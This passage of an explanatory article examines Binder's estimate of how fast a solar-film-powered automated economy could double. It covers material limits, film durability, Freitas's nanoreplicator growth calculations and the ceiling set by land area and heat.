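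### How much could go wrong?

Binder published the estimate online without peer review. He developed the design with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.7, and had a later version, Claude Opus 4.8, size the lightest factory for each process and estimate how long it would take to build. Nobody has built most of these factories, so the most likely error is an omission, which would make the estimated doubling time too short.

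The equation shows how much such errors matter. If every factory took five times as much energy to build, the doubling time would rise from 13 days to 23. It would rise to 21 days if everything in the system took twice as much energy to build, or if the economy spent half of its electricity on something other than building more power supply.

Binder ran such a check himself, replacing his lightweight factories with the amounts of equipment that American industry uses today, according to government input-output tables. The doubling time without delays came to 32 days. His largest departure from current practice was to assume that trucks run around the clock.

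The building times look more optimistic than the weights. An earlier version of the model, described in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, allowed six months for structures and a little over a month for equipment. If every factory for the film took six months to build and used energy evenly over that time, the equation would give a doubling time of about 33 days. Using today's heavier equipment as well would raise it to roughly two months, which is more than four times as long as 13 days but still far shorter than anything glass panels allow.

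### Would the film survive?

In 2023 researchers at Nanjing University reported a tandem cell made of two perovskites, with a certified efficiency of 28%. Perovskites degrade in moisture, heat and light, and the lower layer of this tandem is an especially delicate kind. The cell kept more than 90% of its output through 600 hours of continuous operation in simulated full sun. A good site gets the equivalent of 4.8 hours of full sun a day, so the test delivered about 125 days' worth of light. A year outdoors would expose the cell to about three times as much light, as well as rain, hot afternoons and cold nights.

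A lifetime of 125 days would be long enough for growth, though, because in a stock that doubles every 13 days, only about one film in a thousand is older than that. Once growth stopped, the owners would have to replace the entire stock every 125 days, which would take about 8% of its output. They would also have to recycle the old films.

Engineers have already made the working part of such a film much lighter than Binder needs. In 2024 a group at Johannes Kepler University Linz described perovskite cells less than 2.5 micrometres thick that produced up to 44 watts per gram, and used them to power a small drone. Binder's film would produce about 2.5 watts per gram in full sun, because most of its weight is protective plastic and staples. No one has yet proved that so little plastic can protect the cells for months, over areas far larger than a drone.

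Wind may be a worse problem than moisture. Eleven grams of steel per square metre is about one light tent peg for every one or two square metres. A gale of 30 metres per second has a dynamic pressure of about 540 newtons per square metre, while the film weighs one newton per square metre. Only part of that pressure would act on a sheet lying flat, but any loose edge would catch the wind. Steel takes little energy to make, so using ten times as many staples would add only half a day to the energy payback time of the complete system.

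The battery is also ahead of current practice. Its best catalyst has worked for hundreds of hours in tests, but a year of nightly use would take several thousand. Binder's fallback is a simpler catalyst that would reduce the battery's efficiency only slightly, from 55% to about 50%. Discharging fast enough may be harder. The American company Form Energy sells iron-air batteries that discharge over about 100 hours, and this one has to discharge in a single night. If that required several times as much electrode, the storage would cost correspondingly more.

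### Caesium, iodine and copper

The film needs elements that the world mines in small amounts. Binder estimates how much of each element is needed per terawatt (TW). Dividing current reserves, meaning deposits that companies could mine profitably now, by these amounts gives the system size at which each reserve runs out. The starting point of 18 TW is roughly the world's present energy use.

| Element | Reserves suffice for (TW) | Doublings above 18 TW |
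|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 60 | 1.7 |
| Iodine | 70 | 2.0 |
| Tin | 490 | 4.8 |
| Nickel | 540 | 4.9 |
| Copper | 1,100 | 5.9 |
| Iron | 3,200 | 7.5 |

At 16 days per doubling, caesium and iodine would run short within about a month of reaching 18 TW. Iodine is abundant in seawater, though extracting it costs more, and Binder expects that a perovskite without caesium would work. Both solutions are reasonable over years, but an industry growing this fast would need to have them ready in advance.

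Even the first 18 TW would be difficult, because it would take 1.6 million tonnes of iodine and the world produces a little over 30,000 tonnes a year. Miners would have to increase output many times before the fast doublings could begin.

Binder says that copper would limit growth only once film covered most of the land. By his own figures, copper would become the limit at a little over a quarter of the land if miners used all the copper identified so far. His claim is roughly right only if they also extract the larger amount that geologists expect is still undiscovered. Aluminium could replace much of the copper. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* agreed that motors and transformers wound with aluminium are bulkier than copper ones, but disputed the claim that they are also heavier.

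There is plenty of carbon for the plastic. Film and batteries for 6,000 TW would contain about 22 billion tonnes of carbon, while fossil fuel reserves contain a trillion tonnes. But 22 billion tonnes is more than twice the carbon humanity now emits in a year as carbon dioxide, and a film that lasts one year would need its carbon replaced every year unless the old sheets were recycled.

### What else has to double

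The most serious limitation of the calculation is that it covers only the power system and the factories that build it. It gives the fastest growth that their energy needs permit, but does not show that the rest of the economy could keep up.

The rest of the system could not double that quickly with present production methods. In Binder's input-output model, output takes about five and a half months to double even when energy is free. Machine tools alone would take at least about 20 days to double if making them required as much equipment as it does today. Binder argues that mines and smelters are unlikely to slow growth much, but he accepts that robots, vehicles and computer chips might, because their supply chains are long and he can't estimate from physics the minimum energy and equipment needed to make them.

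His estimates for the whole economy are therefore much slower, at about one to two years per doubling with existing methods, and even that speed would take time to reach. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) also simulates the transition, in which electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time and another two to double again. Doubling in weeks would have to wait until after those years, unless much better machinery were invented during them.

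Vasco Grilo, who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder in September 2026, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This applies especially to the film, because the argument for it is about what physics allows and depends on robots that can do any physical job and owners who choose to reinvest almost everything.

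### Replicators the size of bacteria

Cables, batteries and separate factories account for most of the 16 days. A microscopic machine that collected sunlight and built copies of itself on the spot would need none of them, and could be far thinner than a plastic film.

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how fast self-copying machines could multiply, as part of a study of the danger that they might consume the living world. Most of his scenarios involve machines that eat plants and animals, but one involves an airborne dust of machines that copy themselves from carbon dioxide, water and nitrogen, and run on sunlight.

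A sphere's mass grows with the cube of its radius and the light it catches grows only with the square, so smaller machines copy themselves faster. The time for one copy is

replication time = (4/3 × density × radius × energy per kilogram) ÷ (efficiency × light-sensitive share × sunlight)

Freitas assumed a density of 2,000 kg/m³ and 100 MJ per kilogram of finished machine. A machine with a radius of one micrometre has 2.7 grams of mass, and 0.27 MJ of invested energy, for each square metre of shadow it casts. He assumed that half of its surface collects light, at 10% efficiency, in daytime sunlight of 100 to 400 W/m². The formula gives about 13,000 to 53,000 seconds, or 4 to 15 hours. (Freitas puts the lower end at 11,000 seconds.) A machine a tenth as wide would take a tenth as long.

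Carbon sets a second limit, because carbon dioxide was only 362 parts per million of the air and a machine can collect it only as fast as it drifts into the binding sites. A machine with a radius of one micrometre would take about 12,300 seconds to collect enough, which is close to the faster energy limit. Freitas estimated that the assembly itself might take as little as 100 seconds if energy and materials were always available.

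Ultraviolet light limits how small the machines can be, because it breaks chemical bonds and a very small machine has no room for a shield. Freitas calculated that the smallest machine able to make 64 copies before failing would have a radius of about 275 nanometres, most of it graphite shielding. It would copy itself in about 46 minutes. The descendants of one such machine could block the sun in two days, not counting the time needed to spread around the world.

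At that point the machines would stop multiplying exponentially, because their combined shadow would equal the area of the Earth and new machines would only take light from old ones, as algae do in a crowded tank. Freitas named this the "opacity brake". Their mass would then grow by a constant 140,000 tonnes a second, and they would take another 72 days to use up the remaining carbon in the air.

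Nobody has built a general-purpose molecular assembler, and the figure of 100 MJ/kg comes from theoretical designs. Freitas thought it would be very difficult to make one almost entirely from the four elements that air and water supply in quantity. The energy calculation is more believable, because living cells already achieve similar speeds. Algae at 3% efficiency, spread at only 2.7 grams per square metre, could gather the energy for a copy in about two and a half hours of average sunlight. The dust is fast because it is spread so thinly. For a given mass, it is a worse solar collector than the algae, because each kilogram takes about five times as much energy to make, and the dust is less than twice as efficient.

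Binder concedes that an economy able to do all its work where it collects its energy might double in several days, which is between the film's 16 days and the dust's few hours. The local film without storage doubles in 6.7 days before delays are counted, and its factories account for nearly all of that time. A film that could grow its own copies, as a mat of duckweed does, might double in little more than a day. A local economy without storage would have to shut down at night, and it could not smelt metal in one place with sunlight collected in another.

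### Room for about eight doublings

Land covers about 149 million square kilometres. At 40 W/m², covering all of it with Binder's film would yield about 6,000 TW, 333 times the present 18 TW:

log₂(6,000 ÷ 18) = 8.4 doublings

These doublings would take about four and a half months at 16 days each, but 12 years in an automated economy that used today's panels and doubled every 17 months.

In 2000, Freitas reached the same 6,000 TW for a different machine, a microscopic replicator that lives on rock. He assumed 400 W/m² of sunlight for eight hours a day at 30% efficiency, which also averages 40 W/m². The agreement is partly luck, but it shows that the ceiling depends very little on the collector's material.

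In practice the total would be lower. Because of losses in batteries and long power lines, the complete system needs about 50% more film for each watt delivered, which reduces the total from 6,000 TW to about 4,000 TW. The calculation also assumes that all land, including Antarctica, gets as much sunlight as a good site. People would presumably want to keep the farms and forests too. Leaving two thirds of the land alone would stop growth only 1.6 doublings sooner, which is less than a month at the maximum rate.

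Carl Shulman estimated in 2020 that solar collectors over most of the planet, including floating platforms at sea, could supply more than a thousand times as much energy as civilisation uses, or about ten doublings. The whole Earth has 3.4 times the area of its land, which explains why his estimate was higher than Binder's without any disagreement about solar cells. Including the sea adds less than two doublings, and salt water and storms would be hard on a 100-gram film.

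The last doublings would require very fast construction. At 18 TW, a system doubling every 16 days would be laying about 30,000 square kilometres of film a day, the area of Belgium. The world's factories made roughly 3,200 square kilometres of solar panels in all of 2024. Seven doublings later, the daily area would be 128 times as large.

Heat would limit other energy sources before it limited solar power. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Generating 6,000 TW from nuclear reactors would add about 12 watts to each square metre of the Earth's surface, around three times the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, so collecting it and using it elsewhere only moves the heat.

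The exception is light that the ground would have reflected back into space. If the film absorbed 10% more of the incoming sunlight than the surface beneath it, covering all land would add nearly 6 W/m² averaged over the planet. Clouds and air would have trapped part of that light anyway, but the rest would warm the Earth about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in its atmosphere. Forests are nearly as dark as a solar panel, so covering them would change little. The sunniest deserts are pale, so film there would absorb much more than the sand does. Shulman proposes making other surfaces more reflective to compensate, but this would take up some of the area that the last doubling needs.
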